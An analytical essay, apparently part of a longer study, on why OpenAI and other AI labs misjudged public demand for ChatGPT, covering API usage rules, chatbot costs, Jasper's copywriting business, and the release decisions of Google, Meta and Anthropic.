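Neither familiarity with the model nor knowledge of GPT-4 can explain why the private testers were unenthusiastic. They had not spent a year using the model, and Altman said that no one outside OpenAI knew about GPT-4 at the time.

Part of the answer is probably that the chatbot was of limited use to many of them, as it was to many of the professionals in Noy and Zhang's trial. OpenAI's own employees had found the same with earlier models. When the company launched its API in 2020, it set a goal of finding one task for which its staff used the technology every day. TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025) reports that the company did not reach this goal until ChatGPT came out. GPT-4 can't explain the first two years of that delay, because it did not exist yet.

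Schulman told Manke that he credited a feedback effect, as well as ease of use and perhaps just enough reliability. People show each other how to use the chatbot, he suggested, and get ideas from what others have done. The few dozen private testers had little chance to do this. After the launch, Schulman's Twitter feed filled with screenshots of other people's conversations. On the first day, according to Kahn, a software executive had ChatGPT debug his code, a food blogger got a recipe for chocolate-chip cookies, and an engineer asked for a *Seinfeld* script. Anyone who saw a few such conversations no longer had to wonder what to talk to it about, which Brockman said had been the testers' main problem.

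If Schulman is right, a thousand private testers who could not see each other's conversations might have been as puzzled as the first 50. OpenAI would have needed to test the chatbot on people who knew each other and were free to share what they found, such as the students at one university.

### What the company noticed correctly

Some of what OpenAI observed did point towards a general chatbot. Altman told Stratechery that developers kept trying to chat with the models in the Playground, just because they found it interesting. In one respect this is better evidence than the private test, because nobody had invited the developers to chat there, paid them or sent them daily reminders. Their behaviour also persuaded people at OpenAI that a chat product might be worth building. Altman said they had discussed one even before the API existed, but had thought the models weren't good enough.

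Turley remembered a similar sign from the specialist tools that OpenAI tried before it returned to the general chatbot. Each time the team tested one, people wanted to use it "for all this other stuff", he said in an interview quoted by Lenny Distilled, a website that collects quotations. This seems to conflict with Brockman's memory that testers of the general chatbot could not think of anything to ask. Perhaps a tool for a specific purpose, such as meetings, gave people somewhere to start, and they thought of other uses once they had begun.

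These observations are easy to overrate now. Chat was only a minor use of the API, but Altman has good reason to remember it because it led to ChatGPT. The developers had also signed up for a programming service and liked to experiment with language models. Their habit of chatting with the model was a good reason to build a chatbot, but OpenAI couldn't tell from it how many non-programmers would want to chat with one.

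## Why had the same model drawn so few users through the API?

Developers liked chatting with OpenAI's models in the Playground, yet none of them built ChatGPT first. Altman has said he expected someone to. He remembers OpenAI telling developers that people wanted to use such models through dialogue, and trying to get them to build a chat product, but "people wouldn't quite do it". By his count, the model had been in the API for about ten months when OpenAI built one itself. In an interview with the venture-capital firm a16z, Murati called the API and ChatGPT "fundamentally the same technology", perhaps with a small difference in the human-feedback training, but said the public's reaction was totally different.

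On this account, the API was a long market test, and few people wanted the model until OpenAI presented it well. The main objection is that OpenAI restricted the test, because for much of the time the API was available, its rules kept developers from offering the public a chatbot that would talk about anything.

### OpenAI's rules for chatbots

Developers could experiment with GPT-3 in private, but they needed OpenAI's approval before opening an application to the public. *Understanding use case guidelines*, a chapter in a Packt handbook for developers, warned that OpenAI judged each application individually and that developers could learn the result only by going through the review. An older OpenAI policy required approval before work even began on anything connected with social media, though developers could show unapproved demonstrations at hackathons and to investors.

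Packt's handbook *Exploring GPT-3* uses the example of a program that answered questions only from a file of prepared answers. It says OpenAI's guidelines suggested that such a program was "almost-always approvable", because it had a very limited scope and gave no open-ended responses. ChatGPT is close to the opposite, since it has a broad scope and gives open-ended responses.

In the thread *Safety guidance* on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described Raven, a planned chatbot that could discuss any subject, and an OpenAI representative replied that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case". The developer objected that the written guidelines were softer. They held friendship bots with open-ended topics to a "very high bar", and OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots with extremely strong controls on what they could discuss. But one of the guidelines' examples of clearing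 the bar was to restrict the conversation reliably to a few named topics. A chatbot restricted that way is no longer open-ended, so it made little practical difference whether OpenAI banned open-ended chatbots or only discouraged them.

In a blunter question-and-answer entry on the forum, the answer to a question about open-ended conversational AI was no, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or ask it for medical or legal advice.

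In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that OpenAI had changed the rules when their application was half built, and no longer allowed it. Someone explained in reply that OpenAI was worried about dangers such as false information in a medical emergency or encouragement to self-harm, and that the guidelines limited chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose".

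OpenAI had reasons for this caution. A third developer in the same thread had built a general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3 for private testing. It gave very good answers about where to go in Hawaii, but repeatedly answered that using a certain slur was not racist. The developer had left OpenAI's content filter off, and concluded that the company might be right to approve only some kinds of chatbot.

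### Project December

One programmer opened an unrestricted chatbot to the public anyway. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, got a login for GPT-3's private test from a Twitter follower, though he was not supposed to have it. In the summer of 2020 he used it to launch Project December, a website where anyone could pay $5 to talk to a ready-made character or create a new one by writing a short description and a sample of its speech. *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, San Francisco Chronicle, 2021) describes how Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer in Canada, used the site to create a chatbot that imitated his fiancée, eight years after her death. His first conversation with it lasted ten hours.

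The site attracted little attention until Fagone's article came out in July 2021, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Rohrer then asked OpenAI for more capacity. Days after the article appeared, the company told him it was concerned that people could train racist or overtly sexual chatbots on his site.

Rohrer told CodeNewbie, a podcast for programmers, that OpenAI wanted him to record every conversation and flag some of them, which he considered a gross violation of his users' privacy. He refused. OpenAI ended his access by email at the start of September, and ten days later he warned other developers that the company would "destroy your life's work callously", as Gadgets 360 (2021) reported.

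Rohrer is hostile to OpenAI, so his account may be biased, and he had been using a login he had no right to use. But other developers could see that OpenAI had stopped the best-known open-ended chatbot on GPT-3. It did so just when publicity might have shown how many people wanted such a chatbot.

### When the rules changed

The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows how late the company loosened its review of developers' applications. On 25 October 2022, it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as the application followed the policies. On 9 November, three weeks before launching ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register applications at all and relied on monitoring to catch violations.

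The first public GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, had been in the API since 15 March, 260 days before ChatGPT's release. For the first 224 of those days, developers who had finished a chatbot still had to wait for OpenAI's permission to release it. Someone who started work the day this requirement ended would have had five weeks to release a chatbot before ChatGPT.

The log contains nothing about chatbots, so OpenAI may have relaxed its position on open-ended ones earlier, perhaps when it reorganised the requirements in June 2022. The forum threads come from the GPT-3 period, and they don't rule this out. Altman may instead have been urging developers to build chat products for a particular purpose, such as tutoring, which the rules allowed. Or he may have been encouraging chatbots while colleagues who reviewed the applications were turning them down. In each case, he left out an important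 reason why developers "wouldn't quite do it".

### What the rules don't explain

OpenAI's review applied to products, but people could chat with the model without one. From November 2021, developers in supported countries could open an account without a waiting list and type whatever they liked into the Playground. If the rules had been the only obstacle, word of the Playground might have spread in 2022 as word of ChatGPT did later, at least among people comfortable with a page made for programmers.

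Project December also suggests that the rules were not the only reason for the low use. It offered the public open-ended conversation for about a year, mostly without interference, but did not attract a large audience. Rohrer told CodeNewbie that it had survived by "flying under OpenAI's radar", and the need to stay unnoticed may have discouraged him from advertising it. But he gave the story to at least one newspaper reporter, and many small websites have become famous without advertising.

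Cost was another obstacle, and it was worse for chatbots than for most applications. OpenAI charged for the text that a developer sent to the model as well as for the reply. The model had no memory between requests, so a chatbot had to send the whole conversation again each time the user wrote something. If each exchange of message and reply adds w words, the developer pays for w words on the first exchange, 2w on the second, and so on. A conversation of n exchanges therefore costs

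price per word × w × n(n + 1) / 2

Rohrer remembered paying about 6 cents per thousand words. At that price, a conversation of ten 150-word exchanges would cost about 50 cents, because the developer would be billed for 8,250 words even though the two sides had written only 1,500. A user who had two such conversations a day would cost the developer $30 a month. If a million people had one conversation each, the bill would be about $500,000. OpenAI cut its prices by two-thirds in September 2022, but a developer who drew a million users in a week, as ChatGPT did, would still have owed about $165,000.

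Some developers had already met this problem. In the text adventure game *AI Dungeon*, players typed what they wanted to do, and GPT-2, later GPT-3, described the world around them. According to Rohrer, the game's creator often faced computing bills of $20,000 a month when it offered free demonstrations. Rohrer charged the users of his own Project December, which *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* treats as a sister project to the game. Users paid $5 for 1,000 credits, and a GPT-3 character given 100 credits lasted for about 16 replies before it "died", so each reply cost about 3 cents.

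OpenAI could offer ChatGPT for free because it paid only the computing costs, not the API's list price, and had investors to cover the loss. If an outside developer had offered a free chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and it had become popular, the developer would have gone bankrupt or shut it down within days.

### What did sell

OpenAI's models reached more people through the API than its number of developers suggests, because each developer could have many customers. Altman told Stratechery that GPT-3 was "doing fine", though not great, and that people had built a real business on it only in copywriting, the writing of advertisements and other marketing text.

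Jasper was the largest of these businesses. Its founders ran a struggling marketing-software company called Proof and had just laid off half the staff when they started exploring GPT-3 in October 2020, according to Contrary Research. Three months later they launched a tool for writing Facebook and Google advertisements. Customers filled in a template with details of a product, and the software turned them into a prompt. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, described Jasper as reselling GPT-3 to marketers with a better interface and extras such as a plagiarism checker.

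Jasper's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, reached $42.5 million in its first 12 months. Sacra's *Jasper* forecast that it would pass $75 million in 2022. In October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT's release, Jasper's chief executive announced in *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round* (Rogenmoser, 2022) that investors had valued the company at $1.5 billion. In December Jasper (2022) reported close to 100,000 paying customers over two years and recurring revenue that had more than doubled during 2022, which would put it above $85 million.

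By Sacra's lower figure, that is about $750 a year per customer, or three times what OpenAI would soon charge for a ChatGPT subscription. The true average was probably higher, because Jasper's customer count seems to include everyone who had ever paid. Copy.ai, a smaller rival, tried five products built on GPT-3 before its copywriting tool caught on. Its recurring revenue then grew from $2 million to $10 million in 14 months.

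OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was $28 million. At the start of that year, a single customer of its API was already selling subscriptions worth one and a half times that much. So there was good evidence before ChatGPT that people who weren't programmers would pay a lot for GPT-3 once someone else handled the prompts.

This evidence was only partly about marketers. They write short, persuasive texts for a living, and Jasper had found many of them through its founders' earlier business and through paid advertising. But OpenAI's rules had also helped determine which kinds of business could exist. According to OpenAI's policy log, the company made clear in February 2021 that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts, and it simplified the rules for copywriting in January 2022. Because only some products were allowed, the one that sold best was not necessarily the one that people wanted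 most.

Low use of the API was therefore poor evidence about demand. The rules and prices discouraged anyone from building a free, general chatbot, and the public mostly didn't know the Playground existed. Heaven pointed out that nobody had pitched the earlier versions of the technology to the public. Very few people outside the software business could have come across GPT-3.5 in the months it had been out, though some people at OpenAI remember thinking it had been out too long to surprise anyone much.

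### Which ingredient made the difference

ChatGPT differed from its predecessors in several ways at once. The table compares it with Project December and with two earlier GPT-3.5 models as offered in the Playground.

| | Project December | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | summer 2020 | March 2022 | 28 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
| Base model | GPT-2 or GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
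| Tuned to follow instructions | no | yes, by imitation | yes, with RLHF | yes, with RLHF |
| Trained on the new dialogues | no | no | no | yes |
| Page made for conversation | yes | no | no | yes |
| Price for users | $5 for 1,000 credits | by amount of text | by amount of text | free |

The comparison with text-davinci-003 is the closest thing to a controlled experiment. OpenAI released that model in the same week as ChatGPT, with the same kind of base and the same kind of tuning. Only ChatGPT caused a sensation, so the explanation must lie mainly in the last three rows of the table.

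text-davinci-003 had been out for only two days when ChatGPT gave anyone curious about OpenAI's latest model a free and easier way to try it, so its lack of popularity is weaker evidence than it seems. Comparing how well the two models worked is more informative. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that OpenAI had released another instruction-following model shortly before ChatGPT, evidently text-davinci-003, and that putting a chat page on it would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT (Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*). He thought that model was good at writing and poetry but worse than ChatGPT at sticking to facts and knowing its own limits.

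#### Dialogue training

Fedus said the conversational data had a large effect, and Schulman gave Patel a possible explanation. The earlier instruction models had a vague task, to complete a text in a helpful way, which confused both the model and the people labelling its answers. These labellers already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so they could rate the chat model more consistently, and it developed a more coherent personality. Some faults were also surprisingly easy to correct. Early versions claimed to have sent an email or called an Uber for the user. Schulman said about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things were enough to stop this, and that the model also stopped claiming many other abilities it lacked.

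But these improvements probably don't explain why so many people came in the first week. The conversations people shared then included rap lyrics and a *Seinfeld* script, the sort of writing text-davinci-003 did well. Most of the professionals in Noy and Zhang's trial also handed in roughly what ChatGPT first gave them, so they hardly used its ability to hold a conversation. Dialogue training may have mattered more in getting people to trust the chatbot enough to keep using it.

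#### The chat page

A chat page has to do more than store the conversation. Rohrer found that GPT-3, when given a dialogue to continue, would often write the human's next line too. It would also start repeating itself or echoing the user, and after a few repetitions it would continue the pattern. He wrote thousands of lines of code to hide these problems. People using an untuned model in the Playground had to deal with them on their own.

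Murati and Altman both give the interface much of the credit. In Forbes' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Talks ChatGPT* (2023), Altman said ChatGPT had taken a little fine-tuning and "the right interaction paradigm", and that many people refused to believe this and assumed it must secretly be GPT-4. Project December is the best evidence that a good chat page couldn't make up for an untuned model. It had a chat page with memory more than two years before ChatGPT, and let users design their own characters. Barbeau found two of its ready-made characters disappointing, because one rambled and the other was too clingy.

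#### No need for prompting skill

Jasper's success suggests that many people would pay to avoid writing prompts. ChatGPT spared users this work largely because of instruction tuning, which developers had been able to use since the first InstructGPT models reached the API in January 2021. Easier prompting therefore helps explain why ChatGPT did better than Project December, but explains much less of why it did better than text-davinci-003.

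#### No charge

Many more people tried ChatGPT because it was free. A newcomer could start within a minute, without entering a card number or working out what a thousand words would cost. Price mattered less to people who already knew what they wanted. Jasper's customers were paying far more than $20 a month for help from an older model. New API accounts also came with some free credit, so a curious programmer could have chatted with text-davinci-003 for a while without paying.

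#### Screenshots

Schulman believes that people learned what to do with ChatGPT from each other's conversations. But people could also share their results before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* let them publish texts they had written with the API's help, as long as they made the AI's role unmistakable. Project December's users posted their best conversations on Reddit, where Rohrer first read about Barbeau's simulation. However, readers who wanted to try the same thing had to pay first.

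Sharing and free access strengthen each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot on the first day, and each posts screenshots that bring in two more people, who do the same. After nine more rounds, more than a million people have tried it. If a payment page turns away three out of every four newcomers, each user brings in only half a person on average, and the total never passes 2,000. Reducing the newcomers per user to a quarter makes the final audience more than 500 times smaller.

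Taking away any one ingredient might have stopped ChatGPT's growth, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of its success came from each. The tuned model was probably necessary, since Project December had most of the other ingredients. Given such a model, free access through a simple public page seems to have mattered more than the dialogue training, if Schulman is right that text-davinci-003 would have come close. This judgement applies to the first weeks and depends heavily on the opinion of one well-informed person.

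### Could someone have built it earlier?

Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman replied. He said an outsider could have made something fairly close if GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning, but a single round of training on human-written conversations would not have been enough. The developer would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own replies. Schulman could not remember which models the service covered. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 until August 2023, so in 2022 an outsider would have had to start from the older GPT-3.

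Schulman later made a much bolder claim. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes him as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached "GPT 3.5 level" in 2018 or 2019. TeamDay credits the interview to Patel, but Schulman gave it to Cursor, the maker of a coding tool. It must be later than Patel's, since Schulman talks about using GPT-5 Pro. By then he had left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines.

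To support his claim, he pointed to nanoGPT, a program that one person wrote and that runs on a single machine. It is good evidence that the code for training a language model can be short and simple, but weaker evidence about GPT-3.5. Its usual demonstration reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3.

The computing power would have been hard to find, though not impossible. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The best Nvidia chip that companies could widely buy in 2018, the V100, might have managed 35 trillion a second in practice. A thousand of them would have needed

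3.1 × 10²³ / (1,000 × 3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 8.9 billion / 1,000 ≈ 8.9 million seconds

or about three and a half months. A large company could have afforded that. A few people on their own could not, unless hindsight also showed them how to get the same quality from a much smaller model, which may be what Schulman meant.

TeamDay concludes that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, not computing power or team size. But "full hindsight" supplies that knowledge, and in 2019 nobody knew that a model of this kind would become so capable if it were large enough. Schulman told Patel that even he was not completely sold on the idea after GPT-2 and changed the direction of his work only after GPT-3. His claim is therefore about what was physically possible, and it doesn't show that anyone forecast badly. His comment on text-davinci-003 is stronger evidence that OpenAI misjudged the model, because by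 2022 the company had the knowledge, the model and the computers.

### Was it "an existing model"?

People who describe ChatGPT as an existing model with a new interface are right about the base model and the training method. The launch post called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT.

The description is wrong about the chat model itself, which nobody outside OpenAI and its circle of testers could use before 30 November. It also leaves out much of the work that led to ChatGPT. Schulman and Murati both trace the chatbot back to WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that answered questions by searching the web. Schulman's team concluded from it that people always want to ask follow-up questions, and spent most of 2022 on a conversational successor. The team dropped the emphasis on web search because GPT-3.5 already contained so much knowledge. *Inside OpenAI*, published in *The Pragmatic Engineer*,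 a newsletter about software companies, reports that a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room with Brockman to try out product ideas, with their own code and computer cluster so that they could work like a start-up.

ChatGPT is more accurately described as an existing base model in a new product. Developers had never had the chat model, could not have afforded to give it away, and for a long time would have needed special permission to let the public talk to it freely. OpenAI's staff would have had a good excuse for expecting little of ChatGPT if developers really had ignored the same model for ten months.

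## Did other companies judge the demand better?

At least four other companies had built chatbots on large language models before ChatGPT came out. Their decisions help show whether OpenAI's staff were unusually poor forecasters or made a mistake that almost anyone close to the technology would have made.

| Company | System | Position on 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, first called Meena | mostly in-house |
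| DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet | Sparrow | known from a September 2022 paper |
| Meta | BlenderBot 3 | open to the American public since August |
| Meta | Galactica, a model for scientists | withdrawn about two weeks earlier |
| Anthropic | Claude | working but unreleased |
| Character.AI | role-playing characters | open to the public since September |

The comparison is fair only if these systems were about as good as ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in 2026 that the leading labs had "fairly equivalent systems at the time", according to The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*. Outsiders could not check this in 2022 because companies had not released the systems most likely to match ChatGPT.

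### Shazeer's forecast

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot Meena as a side project around 2018. Google first described it publicly in a 2020 paper, reporting that the team had trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer design used by ChatGPT and its rivals, then joined De Freitas. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications.

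Shazeer predicted in a memo that Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. He and De Freitas asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, then tried to get it into Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly turned them down, according to a Journal article that Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked the two to stay but would not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI.

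This is the clearest known forecast of mass demand from before ChatGPT. The reports of it rely on unnamed people speaking after the event, but Shazeer's resignation makes them credible, since people seldom leave a senior job at Google over a prediction they don't believe.

The memo's forecast was not entirely accurate. Chatbots have not replaced Google's search engine, and OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over 1% of one trillion dollars. The memo is also a selected example. Google employed thousands of researchers, many of them enthusiastic about their own projects, and journalists looked for this memo because later events had made it interesting.

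Shazeer tested his belief with Character.AI, which opened to the public more than two months before ChatGPT and let people talk to imitations of figures such as Socrates, or to stock types such as a psychologist. It found an audience but caused far less excitement than ChatGPT did that November. By 2024 the company had begun to flounder, and Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back, according to Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit*. He left again in June 2026 to join OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Shazeer was right that huge numbers of people would want to talk to a language model, but he first built a role-playing service, while ChatGPT, which took off, helped people with emails and code.

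### Why Google held LaMDA back

Google's managers gave several reasons for refusing. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, told the Journal that leadership thought Meena fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness. He also told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* (2023), that executives always had public relations in mind and remembered Microsoft's racist chatbot, Tay. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, the company dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused an internal dispute.

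None of these reasons depends on how many people would want the chatbot. A company may hold back a product because it expects few users or because it has a lot to lose, and Google had a lot to lose. Alphabet's revenue in 2022 was nearly $283 billion, most of it from search advertising. Losing 1% of that revenue would have cost $2.8 billion, about a hundred times OpenAI's revenue for the year and slightly more than OpenAI later expected ChatGPT to earn in 2024. A Google executive who correctly predicted ChatGPT's sales could therefore still have decided against releasing a chatbot.

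Shazeer's argument may even have counted against him. Grant and Metz explained in The New York Times in December 2022 that people have less reason to click on advertisements if a chatbot answers their question in a few clear sentences. A manager who believed that Meena could replace search might therefore have opposed releasing it.

But such a manager should also have worried that somebody else would build one. Google would then have needed a product ready to release as soon as a rival moved, and it had none. When an interviewer asked Pichai in September 2022 to name Google's competitors, he listed Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and TikTok but not OpenAI. The omission is weak evidence, because a chief executive may not want to advertise a start-up, but it is one of the few indications from before the launch.

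### What Google's leaders failed to foresee

Google's leaders have since said fairly directly that they misjudged the public. Hassabis told Fulterer (2023), in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, that he had not expected ChatGPT to go so viral. Pichai told Newton and Roose (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, that users' response was a surprise, perhaps because Google had focused more on where such models go wrong, while users saw their potential.

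Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI research, made the most specific admission. In an interview with Patel published in February 2025, he said Google had looked at chatbots from the perspective of search, where an answer should ideally be right every time. He said the company "didn't quite appreciate" how useful they could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a text. Noy and Zhang measured large time savings on these kinds of writing task in early 2023.

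Dean's mistake was therefore about usefulness, whereas the guesses in OpenAI's Slack poll were about adoption. OpenAI had good reason to wonder whether anyone would hear about its chatbot. Google didn't have that problem, because more than 500 million people a month were already using Google Assistant. If 1% of them had tried LaMDA there, it would have had five million users, five times as many as ChatGPT had after five days. Google needed to know whether those people would find LaMDA useful.

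Google even had some evidence that people might want a chatbot. Dean recalled that many employees stuck at home during the pandemic enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch. They did so by choice, which Brockman did not remember OpenAI's testers doing. But these were bored technology workers using Meena for company, so Google could not have learned much from them about whether people would use a chatbot for practical tasks such as writing letters to vets.

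Dean had emphasized risk instead when he spoke to employees in December 2022. At a company meeting, one of the most popular questions was whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity, given that Google had had LaMDA for a while. Dean and Pichai replied that Google had similar abilities but would suffer more from mistakes, according to a CNBC report copied by Newsio (2022). Dean said that Google faced greater "reputational risk" and was moving more conservatively than a small start-up. The two explanations are compatible, since Google could have both overrated the risk and underrated the benefit. Dean's later explanation deserves more weight as evidence about foresight, because he had little to gain from admitting that he had missed something.

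### The "code red"

Grant and Metz reported that ChatGPT's release led Google's management to declare a "code red". Pichai reorganised many groups' work, and the company reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop AI products before a conference in May. Their report drew on a memo and an audio recording. Pichai told Newton and Roose that he had not issued a code red himself, though he had asked teams to move urgently and thought others had probably used the phrase in emails.

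ChatGPT showed that the public wanted a chatbot, that people would forgive one for making things up, and that a competitor backed by Microsoft now had one. Any of these could have justified a change of plan, so the emergency doesn't prove that Google had failed to foresee demand. Pichai has stressed people's willingness to forgive mistakes, saying in 2025 that he was excited because he knew "the window had shifted", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

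Pichai also said then that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. Nemade is convinced that Google wouldn't have released the technology without pressure from OpenAI. He had left the chatbot project in 2020, so he was guessing about the plans of 2022, but Google's repeated refusals up to that point support his view.

Google's behaviour after the code red suggests that it really did fear mistakes. It knew by then that tens of millions of people wanted a chatbot, yet it did not open its own, Bard, to the public until March 2023, and it used one of its smaller models. Pichai compared this to racing a souped-up Honda Civic against more powerful cars. The fear was also reasonable, given that Alphabet's market value had fallen by about $100 billion in a day in February, after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard.

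### Meta's two failures

Meta, the owner of Facebook, did release its systems, and the results helped to lower expectations at OpenAI.

BlenderBot 3 was a general chatbot that could search the internet. Meta put it on a public web page in August 2022, mainly to gather conversations for research. Some journalists got it to repeat conspiracy theories, and most people ignored it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said it was boring because Meta had made it so cautious, for instance by having it change the subject when religion came up.

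Meta AI's *galactica 120b* (2022) describes Galactica, a family of models with up to 120 billion parameters, intended mainly for researchers who study language models in science. But Meta opened a demonstration on 15 November 2022 and encouraged everyone to try it, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Meta advertised that Galactica could summarise papers, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that experts found it produced biased and false statements. The team thanked people for their feedback and announced that it had paused the demonstration in a tweet reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

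The tweet is dated 17 November, thirteen days before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's staff had just learned that they would release a chatbot, and Khaleej Times reports that both failures made some of them doubt the project.

Their inference was sensible but too broad. BlenderBot 3's failure was weak evidence that the public would be indifferent to a better chatbot, because it was built on OPT, the Meta model that had done badly in one of the Stanford tests. Galactica attracted plenty of attention, but its problem was that Meta had offered it for scientific writing, where confident falsehoods do the most damage. The lesson for OpenAI was to promise less, which it did by calling ChatGPT a research preview and listing its faults.

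Even someone who treated the two failures as perfect precedents should have been less certain. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from very few trials. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in two trials, that is 1 in 4. Suppose an OpenAI employee expected 30,000 users from a flop and a million from a hit. The average, weighted by those odds, is about 270,000, although the most likely single outcome is still 30,000. People who answer a poll usually give the outcome they think most likely. The low guesses on Slack may therefore have concealed a belief that a hit was possible, and OpenAI would have had to ask for probabilities to find out. (The rule is crude, and a longer list of failed chatbots would lower the odds.)

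### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

At first glance, Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, seems to have had the best foresight. In the summer of 2022 it had about 50 employees and had just finished training a chatbot, Claude, that impressed everyone who worked on it. *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decided to keep testing Claude internally instead of releasing it because he feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. ChatGPT came out about three months later.

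Amodei's worry that a release would start a race shows that he expected the technology to matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that he expected a hit with consumers. A demonstration that impressed only rival laboratories and their investors could have started a race, even if no consumer had ever used Claude. Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic and "a couple of other companies" could see the power of these models, as NDTV reported.

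He said in the same interview that waiting had been very expensive and had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", but he was judging in hindsight. Neither account includes a 2022 estimate of how many people would have used Claude, and Anthropic was slow to offer it to the public even when the demand was obvious. It released Claude to businesses in March 2023 and did not open a public chat page until July. Caution or a shortage of computing power could explain the delay, but if Anthropic had privately forecast a mass market, it would probably have had a page ready.

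Anthropic had given a version of this explanation by March 2023, when it wrote that it had chosen to use the first Claude for safety research instead of deploying it. Even that was more than three months after ChatGPT's release, when it was already widely known how much a chatbot could benefit its maker. The explanation also suits a company whose reputation rests on caution, and Perrigo noted that many people concerned with AI safety trusted Anthropic more because of it. But Anthropic did have Claude and did not release it, even though the company was small and needed money. Fear of a race is a plausible reason, though a team of 50 may have had practical reasons as well.

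Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right to hold back, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Holding back could delay a race only until another company launched, and some OpenAI executives were already worried about being second. Amodei has estimated the delay at a few months.

### What the companies did with their forecasts

None of the large developers acted as if they were confident of attracting tens of millions of users, which would have meant buying computing power, building a free page and preparing for the traffic. OpenAI launched with too few processors, Google could reach half a billion people but had no product ready for them, and Meta's most recent public demonstration had lasted three days. Character.AI came closest to acting on a forecast of mass demand, though for a different kind of product.

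*Big Tech Muscles In* (Weise, Metz and colleagues, 2023), which drew on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, concluded that fear of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble had slowed the big companies down. But ChatGPT's popularity surprised Pichai, Dean and Hassabis, which suggests that they had also underestimated the demand. OpenAI's error was therefore common in the industry.

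These companies did not make independent forecasts, so their shared mistake doesn't show that nobody could have avoided it. Their researchers had often worked together, read the same papers and remembered the same disaster with Tay. In 2026, Hassabis explained the mistake much as OpenAI's employees do, saying that researchers were too close to the systems' flaws to expect the public to find real uses for them. But Shazeer had spent years with the same flaws and still expected enormous demand.

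Google's executives knew of his prediction, but they also heard from many other researchers who were enthusiastic about other projects. They could have tested the prediction by giving the chatbot to a few thousand ordinary users and watching how they used it, which was roughly what Shazeer and De Freitas had been asking for.

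## Can developers now measure a model's usefulness before release?

In 2022 OpenAI's benchmarks left out most of what its customers did, and the people who rated its models' answers didn't need those answers themselves. OpenAI now pays professionals to grade its models on tasks from their own occupations, and it tracks how much of its researchers' work the models finish. Outside groups have timed people working with and without AI. These methods could have corrected some of OpenAI's mistakes about ChatGPT, though probably not the biggest one, misjudging the size of its audience.

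### Grading models on real work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what a model's work is worth before many people have adopted it. The researchers, all at OpenAI, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. The average task takes one of them about seven hours.

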